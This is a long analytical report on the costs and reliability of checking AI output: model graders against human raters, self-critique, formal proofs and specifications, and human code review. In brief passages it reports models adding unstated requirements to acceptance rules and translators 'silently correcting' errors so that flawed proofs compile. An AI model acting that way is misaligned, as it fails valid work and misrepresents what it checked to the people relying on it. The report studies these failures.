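| Starace and colleagues | An attempt to replicate a paper | Tens of expert hours, with no pay rate given | $66 | F1 of 0.83 | Expert graders |
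| Dev and colleagues, essays | A school essay | $6.38 (assistants at $60 an hour) | $0.004 | Model's average error 3 points smaller than the assistants' | Two or three expert graders |
| Dev and colleagues, biology | An answer to a biology question | $5.00 (assistants at $60 an hour) | $0.003 | No significant difference | Three biologists with doctorates |
| Lee and colleagues | An explanation of an image | $0.60 (three raters at $12 an hour) | $0.017 | Judge stricter in 33 of 42 disagreements | The majority of the three raters |

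The F1 score in the PaperBench row combines precision with the share of correct items that the judge accepts. Random grading scored an F1 of 0.49. The points in the RAND rows are percentages of the marking scale.

The model is about 21 times cheaper in the SAFE study, 35 times cheaper in Lee's and at least 1,500 times cheaper in RAND's. Most of the gap between the last two comes from the human side. RAND's assistants took about six minutes over an essay at $60 an hour, while Lee and colleagues assume three raters at a minute each for $12 an hour. Dev and colleagues also repeat their calculation with the pay and fees of a crowdwork platform, about $16 an hour. Grading the 47 essays then costs $79.90 against the model's $0.19, which makes the model about 420 times cheaper. (The report prints 726 times, which doesn't follow from its own figures.)

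The biology result is also weaker than it looks. Dev and colleagues describe the model as equally accurate, but by their own calculation the sample was large enough to detect only a difference of at least 8 points. The test could easily have missed a smaller difference that would matter to a buyer. They call the human comparison a small, preliminary pilot and recommend larger samples.

### Which people the model has to match

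A model can save more money by replacing an expert than by replacing a crowd worker, but the expert may also be harder to match. *Metric Match* (2026) puts the price of labelling by an expert oncologist at up to $500 an hour, about 40 times the pay in Lee's study. Someone who wants to replace that oncologist needs to know how well the model matches oncologists, which a good result against administrative assistants doesn't show.

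How well a model judge agrees with people can depend heavily on which people are chosen. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one model judge with experts and with crowd workers on 1,600 summaries that both groups had rated. The model's scores had a correlation of 0.43 to 0.61 with those of the three experts but only 0.03 to 0.07 with those of the five crowd workers. The crowd workers' combined ratings were reliable, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. The experts predicted those ratings no better than the model did, so the two groups seem to have been judging different things. A buyer would have to decide which group's judgement mattered before using either set of correlations to evaluate the model.

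Even when models are compared with experts, the measured rate of agreement depends on the method of comparison. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 13 studies in which models agreed with experts between 66% and 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. In one study, a model judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time. Agreeing with at least one expert is easy because, when experts split over a yes-or-no question, either answer matches at least one of them.

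A fairer test is whether the model agrees with people as well as they agree with each other. *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026) applies this test to judging whether images and captions match. It measures agreement using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.57 to 0.61 against individual annotators, slightly below the annotators' scores of 0.64 to 0.68 against each other. It scored 0.65 against their majority vote, which makes it look closer to human than it was. On a second set of images, o3 labelled 6,554 pairs for about $6, or roughly a tenth of a cent each. These results make a strong case for using the model on tasks like this, where a few wrong labels do little harm.

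### Agreement is not accuracy

In the SAFE study, the 72% agreement rate between SAFE and the crowd workers understated SAFE's accuracy. If both were right whenever they agreed, and the 100 disagreements were typical of the rest, SAFE was right about 93% of the time. The true figure may be lower, since both could have made the same mistake.

A useless checker can also have a high agreement rate. Suppose 90% of outputs are correct and a flawless expert provides the reference verdicts. A checker that accepts everything agrees with the expert 90% of the time but catches no errors. A second checker accepts 83% of the correct outputs and rejects 83% of the wrong ones, so it agrees with the expert only 83% of the time. But 97.8% of the outputs it accepts are correct, compared with 90% for the first checker. A buyer who chose by agreement rate would pick the worse checker, so buyers need to see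 the false acceptance and false rejection rates separately.

### What people supplied before the model started

The prices in the table exclude the cost of preparing rubrics. In PaperBench, each rubric took several weeks to prepare with one of the original paper's authors. Suppose an expert earns $100 an hour, writing a rubric takes 120 hours, and grading an attempt without a rubric takes 30 hours. The rubric costs $12,000 and each machine grade saves $2,934, so the savings exceed the rubric's cost on the fifth attempt. A benchmark that grades hundreds of attempts easily recovers that cost, but an office that needs one report checked won't, unless it can use a general rubric for many reports.

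RAND's graders also relied on instructions that already contained much of the expertise. Biologists with doctorates had written a separate list of up to 22 marking points for each biology question. Having a model refine a rubric could make grading less accurate. On a test of whether chatbots had gone along with harmful requests, GPT-4.1's average error rose from about 10% of the scale with the original rubric to 44% with the refined one.

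The price per item also leaves out the cost of calibration. Dev and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates assume expert grades already exist, and that collecting them would cost extra. In the earlier worked example, the five-cent checker would have to replace about 500 human checks before the savings covered the cost of calibrating it. Brand, who is optimistic about automated assessment, concedes that it is hard to prove the quality of any scoring method.

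These costs become small per item in high-volume work with a stable rubric, so the case for model grading still holds for routine marking, labelling and comparison with a known document. The same reasoning does not apply to one-off work whose standards nobody has written down, however cheap the model becomes.

These results also do not show that a model can check its own work. In RAND's study, GPT-4.1 graded essays by school pupils and biology answers from another model. SAFE used a search engine, and the PaperBench judge had the original paper, the rubric and a record of what happened when the code ran. Even if that judge graded its own attempt, it would be using outside information, so this would not be self-verification.

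## The view that a machine check needs something outside the model

People who hold the third view think outside information like this makes a cheap machine check trustworthy. In their view, a model may propose an answer, a patch or a proof, but the check should rely on a program, a measurement or a source.

### Self-critique against a sound checker

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested this idea on puzzles whose answers a short program can check without error. In Game of 24, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24, and the program calculates the result. In graph colouring, the player colours the points of a network so that no two linked points match, and the program checks each link. In Blocksworld, the player gives a series of moves that turns one arrangement of blocks into another, and the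 program simulates the moves. Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with the usual words replaced by unrelated ones.

GPT-4 attempted 100 instances of each puzzle. In the self-critique arrangement, GPT-4 judged in a separate query whether its answer was right, so this was a fresh-context check. If it rejected the answer, it received its critique and all its earlier attempts and tried again, for up to 15 rounds. In a second arrangement, the program checked the answers and told GPT-4 only that an answer was wrong. In a third, the program checked 15 attempts at the original question, and GPT-4 got no feedback.

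| Puzzle | Solved in one attempt | Solved with self-critique | Solved with program, told "wrong" | Solved with program, no feedback | GPT-4's false acceptance rate | GPT-4's false rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 28% | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 40% | 6.5% | 95.8% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 68% | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 9% | 0.5% | 97.1% |

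Self-critique made the results worse on three of the four puzzles. The sharp drop in graph colouring came from false rejections. GPT-4 solved 16 instances at the first attempt, but a checker that rejects 95.8% of correct colourings would keep fewer than one of them on average, and the later attempts were usually wrong. Checking a colouring is about as simple as checking a sudoku, so a particular model can find it hard to check a task that is easy to check in principle.

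Without a checker, GPT-4 did hardly better with 15 attempts than with one. When Stechly and colleagues took the most common of the 15 answers, it solved 6%, 14%, 42% and 4% of the puzzles. They conclude that most of the gain comes from combining many guesses with a reliable checker, and that the content of the feedback matters little. Blocksworld is an exception, since telling GPT-4 about its first mistake raised its score from 60% to 87%. The checking program also has a benefit that the scores don't measure, which is that it never accepts a wrong answer, so the user knows which puzzles remain unsolved.

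GPT-4 is now an old model, as are the models that Huang and colleagues tested at about the same time, with similarly little benefit from self-correction. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) includes a newer test, in which GPT-5.3-Codex judged 527 *specifications* (precise statements of what a program must do) that it had written. Concrete test cases showed that 191 of them were wrong. The model rejected only 26 of the other 336, a false rejection rate of 8%, and its check raised the share of correct specifications from 64% to 86%. This is a useful improvement and a very different result from GPT-4's collapse on graph colouring, although the tasks differ too much to measure progress by comparing them. But the model also accepted 49 of the wrong specifications, or 26%, which the test cases caught.

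### What tests and proof checkers establish

A software test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. For example, if a model writes a function to identify leap years, the tests might cover 2000, 2023 and 2024. A function that checks only whether the year is divisible by four would pass all three, but it would wrongly count 2100 as a leap year, because century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. The tests show only that the function's answers for three years matched the expected ones, which could themselves be wrong. Cunningham lists passing a specific test as easy to verify and fulfilling a specification as hard to verify.

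A proof can show that a leap-year function is correct for every year. Someone first specifies in a formal language, such as Lean, that for every year the function returns "true" exactly when the year is divisible by 4 but not by 100, or is divisible by 400. A person or a model then writes a proof, which is a chain of steps leading to that statement. The checker's *kernel*, a small program at its core, checks that each step follows from the definitions, the rules of logic and earlier results. If any step fails, the kernel rejects the proof.

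Lean also lets an author mark a gap in a proof with a placeholder or assume a new axiom, so a buyer has to rule these out. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) accepts a model's proof only if the file compiles, no placeholder remains and the model has added no axioms.

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that writing proofs is an ideal job for language models because the checker rejects any nonsensical proof and the model has to try again. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) points out that a model has some probability p of finding a proof if a statement is true, and zero probability if it is false. An accepted proof therefore shows that the statement is true, but a failed attempt doesn't show that it is false, because the model may have missed a proof.

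In the earlier formula, f is zero, so precision is 100% however unreliable the generator is. Retrying is therefore safe, whereas it helps little when wrong code can pass the tests. If p is 0.2, at least one of ten independent attempts to prove a true statement will succeed 89% of the time, and no number of attempts will prove a false one. These guarantees cover only the statement as written in Lean, which may differ from the intended one.

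### What a proof costs

Until recently, such certainty took a great deal of work. The standard example is seL4, an operating system core with 8,700 lines of code. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) puts the effort at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. At an assumed $200,000 per person-year, that is $4 million, or about $460 per line of code. For CompCert, a verified compiler, the proofs are eight times as long as the program, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). Smaller proofs were also slow. category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a July 2025 proof that took four person-weeks to show that any transaction a payment system accepts can cover its fees.

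In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presented proofs that Claude wrote with the company Theorem for 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks. The work started from *fuzz tests*, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude proved that 239 such test programs exit normally, without a crash or a memory error, on any input under 64 megabytes. The kernel of Rocq, another proof checker, checked the proofs. Claude also patched some bugs. Some targets remain unproved.

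The newer project proves less than seL4 did. The seL4 proof shows that the code does exactly what its specification requires, whereas Claude's proofs show that the test programs don't crash. Claude's proofs also assume a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, and they depend on a formal model of the processor and of Linux. A library can meet all these conditions and still do the wrong thing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) concerns faults of this kind, in which software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should behave, such as an online shop letting a customer use the same voucher twice. Automated tools rarely detect these faults because nothing crashes.

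The largest cases are in mathematics. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The original proof fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors. If all of them had worked on all 24 days, their labour would come to about two person-years, excluding any earlier preparation and the cost of running the agents.

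The translation also exposed errors in the published articles. Most were minor, such as misprints or missing conditions, but Axiom singled out 34 departures from the published record as significant. The most substantial concerned a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, and the Lean proof uses a different argument instead. Mathematicians had relied on this literature for decades, and the machine check found faults that expert readers had missed or left uncorrected.

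Such projects no longer need a company behind them. Traytel (2026), in *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage*, had Claude translate a relative's unpublished paper on financial mathematics into the proof assistant Isabelle. The translation took three weeks on an ordinary subscription and came to over 100,000 lines. Traytel, who calls himself "quite clueless" about financial mathematics, mostly encouraged Claude to keep going. Isabelle can check the proof without an expert's help, but the main theorem's statement is complicated, and only someone who understands the subject can tell whether the formal version matches the paper.

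### When the test or the statement is wrong

The main objection to the external-check view is that somebody still has to confirm that the test or formal statement expresses what people wanted. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), writing for a company that does formal verification, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that this step has become the bottleneck now that proofs are easy to produce. This is consistent with Catalini and colleagues' account, in which the cost falls for the part of the work that machines can measure but not for the judgement that remains.

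*More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) examined 90 AI-written repairs to Django, a web framework, all of which had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. A second, stricter set of tests rejected 60 and accepted 30. It then reviewed each repair with the help of AI agents and overturned 11 of these verdicts. Eight rejected repairs were correct. Seven of them had failed because a test required some detail of the official repair that was not specified in the task, such as the wording of a message, and the eighth because the test itself was broken. Three accepted repairs were wrong on inputs that neither set of tests had tried.

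The sample includes many bad repairs by design, so it can't be used to estimate how common they are. It does show that stricter tests can fix one kind of error and add another. Even a correct repair may not get into the product, because the software's maintainers may reject it for being hard to read or for duplicating existing code.

Models increasingly write the tests as well. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) found that models asked to write acceptance rules for code added requirements that the task never stated, which makes valid answers fail. Letting a model see the code while it writes the specification is also risky. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), only about a quarter of faulty programs received a specification that was well formed and matched the requirements. When a faulty program passed, it was usually because the code had misled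 the model about what was wanted, which explained 82% of such cases for GPT-5.5. In the leap-year example, a model that read the faulty function might specify "true when the year is divisible by four", and the proof checker would then accept a valid proof of the wrong rule.

Mathematical statements go wrong in similar ways. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set has a maximum. (For a curve, this means that an unbroken line over a closed, bounded stretch has a highest point.) It gives three Lean versions, all of which compile:

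- The correct version has a non-empty set, and some point x in it where the function is at least as high as at every point y.
- The second version forgets to require that the set has any points in it. It is false, because an empty set has no highest point.
- The third swaps the order, so that for every y there is some x where the function is at least as high. This is true of any function at all, since x can be y itself.

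Nobody will prove the second version, and the repeated failures may lead someone to recheck the statement. The third is more dangerous because it has a one-line proof that Lean will accept.

In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), an AI agent translated 227 mathematical statements into Lean, using the compiler's error messages to repair its attempts. Of these, 198 compiled, but only 131 also passed the study's test of meaning. Human reviewers examined the other 67 and confirmed that 54 were wrong, so at least 27% of the statements that compiled were mistranslated. Seven systems that translated each statement in one attempt had smaller gaps between the number of statements that compiled and the number that also passed the test. Evidently, repairing a statement until it compiles can change its meaning. *Lean-GAP* (2026) cites a higher figure from a project called FormalMATH, where 60.7% of well-formed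 Lean statements failed a check of their meaning.

One of the confirmed errors involved a convention in Lean's mathematics library that sets the inverse of a matrix to zero when it has no inverse. The agent's statement about groups of matrices left out the condition that the matrices be invertible. A set containing only the zero matrix then satisfied every condition, although it isn't a group of the intended kind. A reader who didn't know the convention could easily have approved the statement.

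Translation is also less reliable when the reasoning is wrong, which is when the check matters most. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that turns students' proofs into Lean one step at a time. Experts judged that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 incorrect ones, a rate about eleven times as high. One of the main causes was that the system quietly fixed students' mistakes to get the steps to compile.

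*FaithformBench* (Cornish and colleagues, 2026) calls this "silent correction". One of its test steps is the false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 45, since adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. A model built for such translation specified that x was a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. Tolmach and Klaus report that every specialised translator in the study made silent corrections, and that the ones best at translating correct statements made the most. A buyer who tested translators only on correct mathematics might therefore choose the wrong one.

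With software, the formal version may also describe a different program. Tolmach and Klaus report that researchers asked Claude to model how Etcd, a data store, keeps several computers in agreement. Claude returned essentially the textbook description of the general method. That description passed every automatic check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading models, such descriptions scored close to 100% on syntax and about 46% on whether they matched the real program. Claude's proofs for the 123 libraries avoid this problem because they are about the compiled programs themselves.

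### Checking the specification instead of the work

The usual reply is that a specification is much shorter than the work it governs. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Wiles's 1995 proof took up 129 pages, and people needed months to verify it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote a Lean proof in 11 days, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. A reader who trusts Lean has to check only the one-line statement and the definitions it uses. Even if an intermediate theorem isn't what was intended, it does no harm as long as the final theorem still follows.

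Like a grading rubric, a specification takes a lot of work to prepare but can be reused, so it makes up for that work soonest on a program that changes often. Reuse can go as far as building the specification from existing tests, as with the 123 libraries, whose fuzz tests only had to be turned into formal statements.

The argument is weaker when the statement is long or depends on many definitions. The classification of finite simple groups includes 18 infinite families and 26 individual groups, and a mistake in defining any of them would change the theorem. The problem is often worse for software. Tolmach and Klaus point out that seL4 needed years of expert work on its specification. Even for a simple task queue, someone has to decide which operations can interrupt each other and whether the computer may run out of memory. Kleppmann accepts that writing specifications takes expertise and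 careful thought, but expects it to be far quicker than writing proofs by hand.

People can also test a specification before relying on it. *VerusEval* (2026) tests whether specifications accept examples of correct behaviour and reject examples of incorrect behaviour. One model-written specification, for a function that should return the shortest list in a collection, required the result to have the right length but not to come from the collection. A made-up list of that length would have passed, so testing one exposes the fault. Finding such examples is much easier than reading thousands of lines of proof, although a specification can still fail on a case nobody tried.

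For large projects, *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* has reviewers compare each formal statement with the original textbook. If a statement is unfaithful, they undo it and everything that depends on it, even if Lean has accepted all the proofs. A faithful statement counts as progress even if it hasn't been proved.

### Work without a formal statement

Nobody can write a complete specification for a good business plan or a fair summary of a meeting. Stechly and colleagues expect practical systems to combine several partial checkers. For a travel plan, a program can confirm that the connections are possible and the total is within budget, but not that the trip will be enjoyable. Passing every partial check is weaker evidence than a proof, and the buyer needs to know what the checks left out.

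A program can confirm that a quotation appears word for word in a source document, but it takes judgement to decide whether the document supports the conclusion a writer draws from it. If a model makes that judgement, the result still depends partly on the model. Checking against the source is nevertheless better grounded than checking from memory, because a person can open the cited passage and settle a dispute quickly.

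In *Theorist Toolbox*, Koren (2026) tries to build external checks for economic theory, where researchers seldom have formal statements to work from. He gave Claude Opus 4.8 one problem about grade inflation in three setups. In the first, Claude wrote a single careful proof. In the second, OpenAI's Codex tried to refute Claude's claims while simulations tested the numbers. In the third, several agents worked like a research team, with a reviewer who could reject results and a list of everything still unproved.

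The second arrangement caught three false claims, and the reviewer in the third rejected an entire line of work. Only the simulations are strictly external, since Codex and the reviewer are models too. Koren tried only one problem and stresses that the resulting mathematics is unverified. Still, his comparison suggests that judging work by its appearance is risky, because the single careful proof looked the most finished of the three but had received the least checking.

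## What human checking costs and how much it misses

Few studies have measured what human checking costs or how accurate it is, even though machine checking has to be judged against it. People who compare the two often assume that human checking is expensive but accurate. The best evidence on cost comes from studies that timed people at work.

### Timing developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial run by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used the Cursor code editor with Claude 3.5 or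 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). On 44 tasks with usable screen recordings, the programmers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the model's output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Three-quarters of them said they read every line of AI-written code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it.

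Checking explains only part of the slowdown. If a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, checking accounts for 9% of the 119, or about 11 minutes, so the task would still take 108 minutes if checking took no time. The programmers also had to write prompts, wait for answers and sometimes throw away an hour's work with the model. But the 9% leaves out the time of a second developer, who typically reviewed the finished change, because the trial timed only the author.

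METR (2026) began a second study in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for the returning programmers and 4% less for the new ones, but both confidence intervals run from a clear speedup to a 9% slowdown. METR considers the data weak because 30% to 50% of the programmers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and others declined to take part. The study therefore probably missed the work where AI helps most. METR thinks it likely that AI sped programmers up more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier. These estimates cover total time, so they don't show whether checking now takes more or less than 9% of that time.

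### What review does to the savings

The GDPval study covers a much wider range of office work. Its tasks took experts 404 minutes on average, and reviewing a model's attempt took 109 minutes, or 27% as long. The study's cost formula, in which the expert reviews one attempt and redoes the task if it falls short, also works for time:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

An expert takes 404 minutes to do a task from scratch. GPT-5 produces its attempt in 4.5 minutes, which is 90 times faster, but an expert then spends 109 minutes reviewing it and redoes the task in the 61% of cases where experts don't prefer the model's attempt to the human version. The average total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes, so using GPT-5 saves 44 minutes a task and makes the work 1.12 times faster. The same steps cost $307, compared with $361 for the expert alone.

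Trying the model first saves time only if its success rate multiplied by the time an expert would take (w × H) is greater than the time needed to run the model and review its output (M + R). On these figures, the model has to succeed on at least 28% of tasks to save time and 24% to save money. GPT-4o succeeded on 12.5%, so a firm that tried it first would have spent about $402 a task, more than the expert alone would have cost.

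Patwardhan and colleagues also calculate the cost if the expert keeps asking GPT-5 to try again. Each round costs $86.76, and at a 39% success rate it takes an average of 2.56 rounds to get a good result, for a total of about $222. This assumes that every attempt has the same 39% chance. If GPT-5 always succeeded on 39% of tasks and always failed on the others, a second round would add $53 to the average cost without producing any more good results. That would bring the total to $360, and nearly all the savings would disappear. The actual cost is probably somewhere in between, since an expert can improve the prompt after a failure and will review the second attempt faster.

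Later models do much better. *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports a success rate of 84.9% for OpenAI's model, counting ties with the human version as successes. The expected cost, excluding the model's fee, is $86 + 0.151 × $361, or $141. Review makes up 61% of that, compared with 28% for GPT-5.

Checking work in an office may take more or less than the 109 minutes. The study timed experts the first time they graded a task, when they had to read the request and the reference files and rank two or more pieces of work. A manager who already knows the task and has one draft to read could be quicker. Someone who has to sign the work might take longer, because ranking reports doesn't require tracing every figure in them.

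### Code review under load

Programmers on shared projects usually submit each change as a *pull request*, which colleagues can read and comment on before someone merges it into the product. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites GitHub's report that AI agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied merged pull requests from 224 organisations with open-source AI projects. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were in use, with the nine months to June 2026. By the end, the median regular contributor was submitting 183% more code. People still reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, as they had before. But their comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of the earlier rate on those pull requests and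 to 36% on ones with signs of AI use.

Nearly three times as much code, with a little under half as many comments per line, means roughly 30% more comments overall. Reviewers may therefore be doing more work in total while looking less closely at each line. The calculation is rough because the two figures come from different sets of pull requests. Comments are also an imperfect sign of attention, since cleaner code needs fewer of them and an automatic reviewer may already have caught the obvious faults.

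Human review fell most for accounts that merge at least 300 pull requests in a quarter, usually with the help of automation. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024 and under 30% later. The later figure is about 40% if we follow the same active projects throughout.

Faros AI's *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) has the most dramatic numbers, using activity records from 22,000 developers. It compares the quarters when each team used AI least and most. Between them, the median time in review rose by 441.5% and the average by 199.6%, while the number of pull requests merged with no review rose by 31.3%. These times measure how long a change stays in the review stage, including time the reviewer spends on other work. If a reviewer opens a change on Monday and approves it on Thursday, the record shows three days, but the reviewer may have spent perhaps 20 minutes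 on it. Other things may also have changed at the companies as their use of AI grew, and Faros sells software for managing these problems.

Some evidence points to faster review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests were merged faster on average than people's, although those from four of the five agents drew more comments. Agents' pull requests may be merged faster because their changes are smaller and more focused. Even when each review is quick, enough of them can overwhelm reviewers.

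Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, treats the load on reviewers as the number of submissions multiplied by the time each one needs. If the load grows by 30% a year, an illustrative rate, doubling a fixed number of reviewers means they fall behind only 2.6 years later. Naito writes about patents, court filings and academic papers, where anyone can submit work and no program can settle whether it is right. Naito does not count machine checks as reducing the load, arguing that somebody would have to verify the machine.

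### What people report

Surveys of checking time are easier to find than measurements. Trattner (2026), in *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, cites two. Workday, which sells software for managing staff and finances, published a survey of 3,200 AI users at large companies, in which rework consumed nearly 40% of the time AI had saved. Researchers from Stanford and BetterUp, a workplace coaching company, surveyed 1,150 American employees about "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but isn't. The employees reported spending nearly two hours dealing with each piece.

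Both companies sell services to employers who might want to reduce such losses, and both surveys rely on people's own estimates. Programmers in METR's trial believed afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20%, when it had added 19%. If people can be wrong about whether AI saved them time, they are unlikely to estimate accurately how much of the saving they lost to rework.

Surveys are more useful for learning what bothers people. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 60.7% of the reviewers described low-effort AI pull requests from newcomers as a problem, including 25.9% who called them a major problem.

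Trattner also asked three Norwegian news organisations what their human checks cost, and none of them had measured it. At the regional daily Bergens Tidende, a model writes a short version of each finished story. The newspaper's development editor estimates that the reporter spends a few seconds to a couple of minutes checking it, and that an editor then spends another minute or two. Writing the short version by hand takes three to five minutes. He guesses that one in ten of the model's versions needs a fix, usually for clumsy grammar or a missed main point. Trattner discloses that the newspaper helps fund the research centre he directs.

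At the longest he allows, the two checks take about four minutes in total, so the saving could be small. But an editor would presumably read a human-written version too, so only the reporter's two minutes count against the three to five minutes. The reporter is fast because they already know what the story says. An outsider would have to read the whole story first, which could easily take longer than the reporter took to write the summary.

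### Why checking can take as long as doing

In *Catching AI’s mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), an opinion article republished by the Kansas Press Association, the Georgia Tech engineer Karen Feigh calls the time and mental effort of checking AI output the "verification burden". She argues that people usually know when something they are making is finished, or at least good enough, but have no such signal when checking. They don't know whether there is an error, where it might be or what it would look like.

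Suppose a budget has 200 formulas and each takes 30 seconds to check. If exactly one is wrong, the checker finds it after 50 minutes on average. If none is wrong, the checker needs 100 minutes to establish that, so confirming that a budget is correct takes longer than finding the error in a faulty one. Finding one error also doesn't prove that there isn't a second. The person who built the budget knew which formulas were tricky and could have spent most of the 100 minutes on those.

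Finding an error also creates more work, because someone has to correct it and then check the correction. Feigh cites research in which people were less likely to fix a mistake they had found if fixing it took more effort. She adds that checking is discouraging when the output is usually right, and that people gradually become less vigilant. These problems don't depend on feedback latency, which makes up most of the cost in Catalini and colleagues' model.

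Feigh overstates the evidence from METR's trial by writing that completion times rose "when a verification step was included". The trial, by Becker and colleagues, compared work with and without AI, not work with and without checking. The time its programmers spent on review supports a more modest version of her point.

### How often people miss errors

Some evidence on human accuracy comes from studies that set out to test models. In the SAFE study, crowd workers disagreed with the model on 28% of the facts. The researchers' rulings suggest that the workers were wrong in 76% of those cases, which means they mislabelled at least 21% of all the facts.

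Experts are not reliable enough to serve as a perfect standard either. In the GDPval study, two professionals who compared the same pieces of work agreed 71% of the time. Suppose each comparison has a right answer, and each expert independently finds it with probability a. Two experts agree if both are right or both are wrong, so:

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.71

This gives a = 0.82, so a single expert would be wrong 18% of the time. The estimate is crude. Graders also considered style and layout, where there may be no right answer, so some disagreements were probably matters of taste. If experts tend to make the same mistakes, however, their accuracy is lower than their agreement suggests. When other experts reviewed GPT-5 attempts that had lost to the human version, 23% of their ratings favoured the model's version.

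Controlled experiments show that people sometimes make mistakes because they follow AI. Feigh describes a large study of consulting teams in which using AI led more people to a wrong conclusion on some tasks. In another study Feigh describes, reading the AI's reasoning helped people catch mistakes on easy questions but not on hard ones. This suggests that explanations, a common remedy for over-reliance, help least when people most need help.

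Errors also get through established review systems. Naito cites a count of papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and USENIX Security, a computer security conference. About one in twenty contained at least two references that an AI had probably invented. This isn't a false acceptance rate, because nobody knows how many papers with invented references the reviewers rejected. Many reviewers probably never looked at the references, so the count may not show that they were fooled. A program is better suited to confirming that cited papers exist, since it can search a database for every reference at very little cost.

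AI may have written some of the reviews that organisers count as human checks, so a buyer who pays for human checking may get a machine check at the same price. Naito also cites an estimate that AI wrote 21% of the reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, another AI conference, without any human writing.

Checks appear to get worse when checkers have less time per item. According to research cited by Naito, patent examiners get fewer hours per application after a promotion. They then search less, grant more patents and grant weaker ones, so their false acceptance rate rises. If code reviewers respond to a growing queue in the same way, the falling number of comments per line suggests less accurate reviews as well as a heavier workload.

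Using AI may also weaken the skills that checkers need. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers who used AI while learning a new library were worse at reading and debugging code than those who did not. They also cite an older experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for a decision checked more and deferred less to the automated system. A firm can therefore influence how well people check, and a miss rate measured on volunteers who were not accountable for the work may not apply to professionals who are.

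### Adding the reviewer's mistakes to the bill

Suppose that the reviewer in the GDPval calculation is not always right, but reaches the right verdict 82% of the time, on good and bad attempts alike. The expert then redoes the bad attempts that the reviewer catches and also some good ones that the reviewer wrongly rejects:

share redone = (1 − w) × 0.82 + w × 0.18

The table compares this reviewer with a flawless one. It assumes the expert's own version is always good enough, and the GPT-5.5 rows leave out the model's fee.

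| Model | Reviewer | Tasks redone | Expected bill per task | Accepted attempts that fall short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Flawless | 61% | $307 | 0% |
| GPT-5 | Right 82% of the time | 57% | $293 | 26% |
| GPT-5.5 | Flawless | 15% | $141 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | Right 82% of the time | 28% | $186 | 4% |

With GPT-5, the worse reviewer leads to a smaller bill because some bad attempts pass and nobody pays to redo them. The firm appears to save $68 a task compared with the $361 expert. But 11% of all tasks end with a substandard attempt in use, so the firm saves money only if each of those does less than about $620 of damage. Many would do far less, since experts most often rated GPT-5's losing attempts acceptable but weaker than the human version, though they rated about 29% bad or catastrophic.

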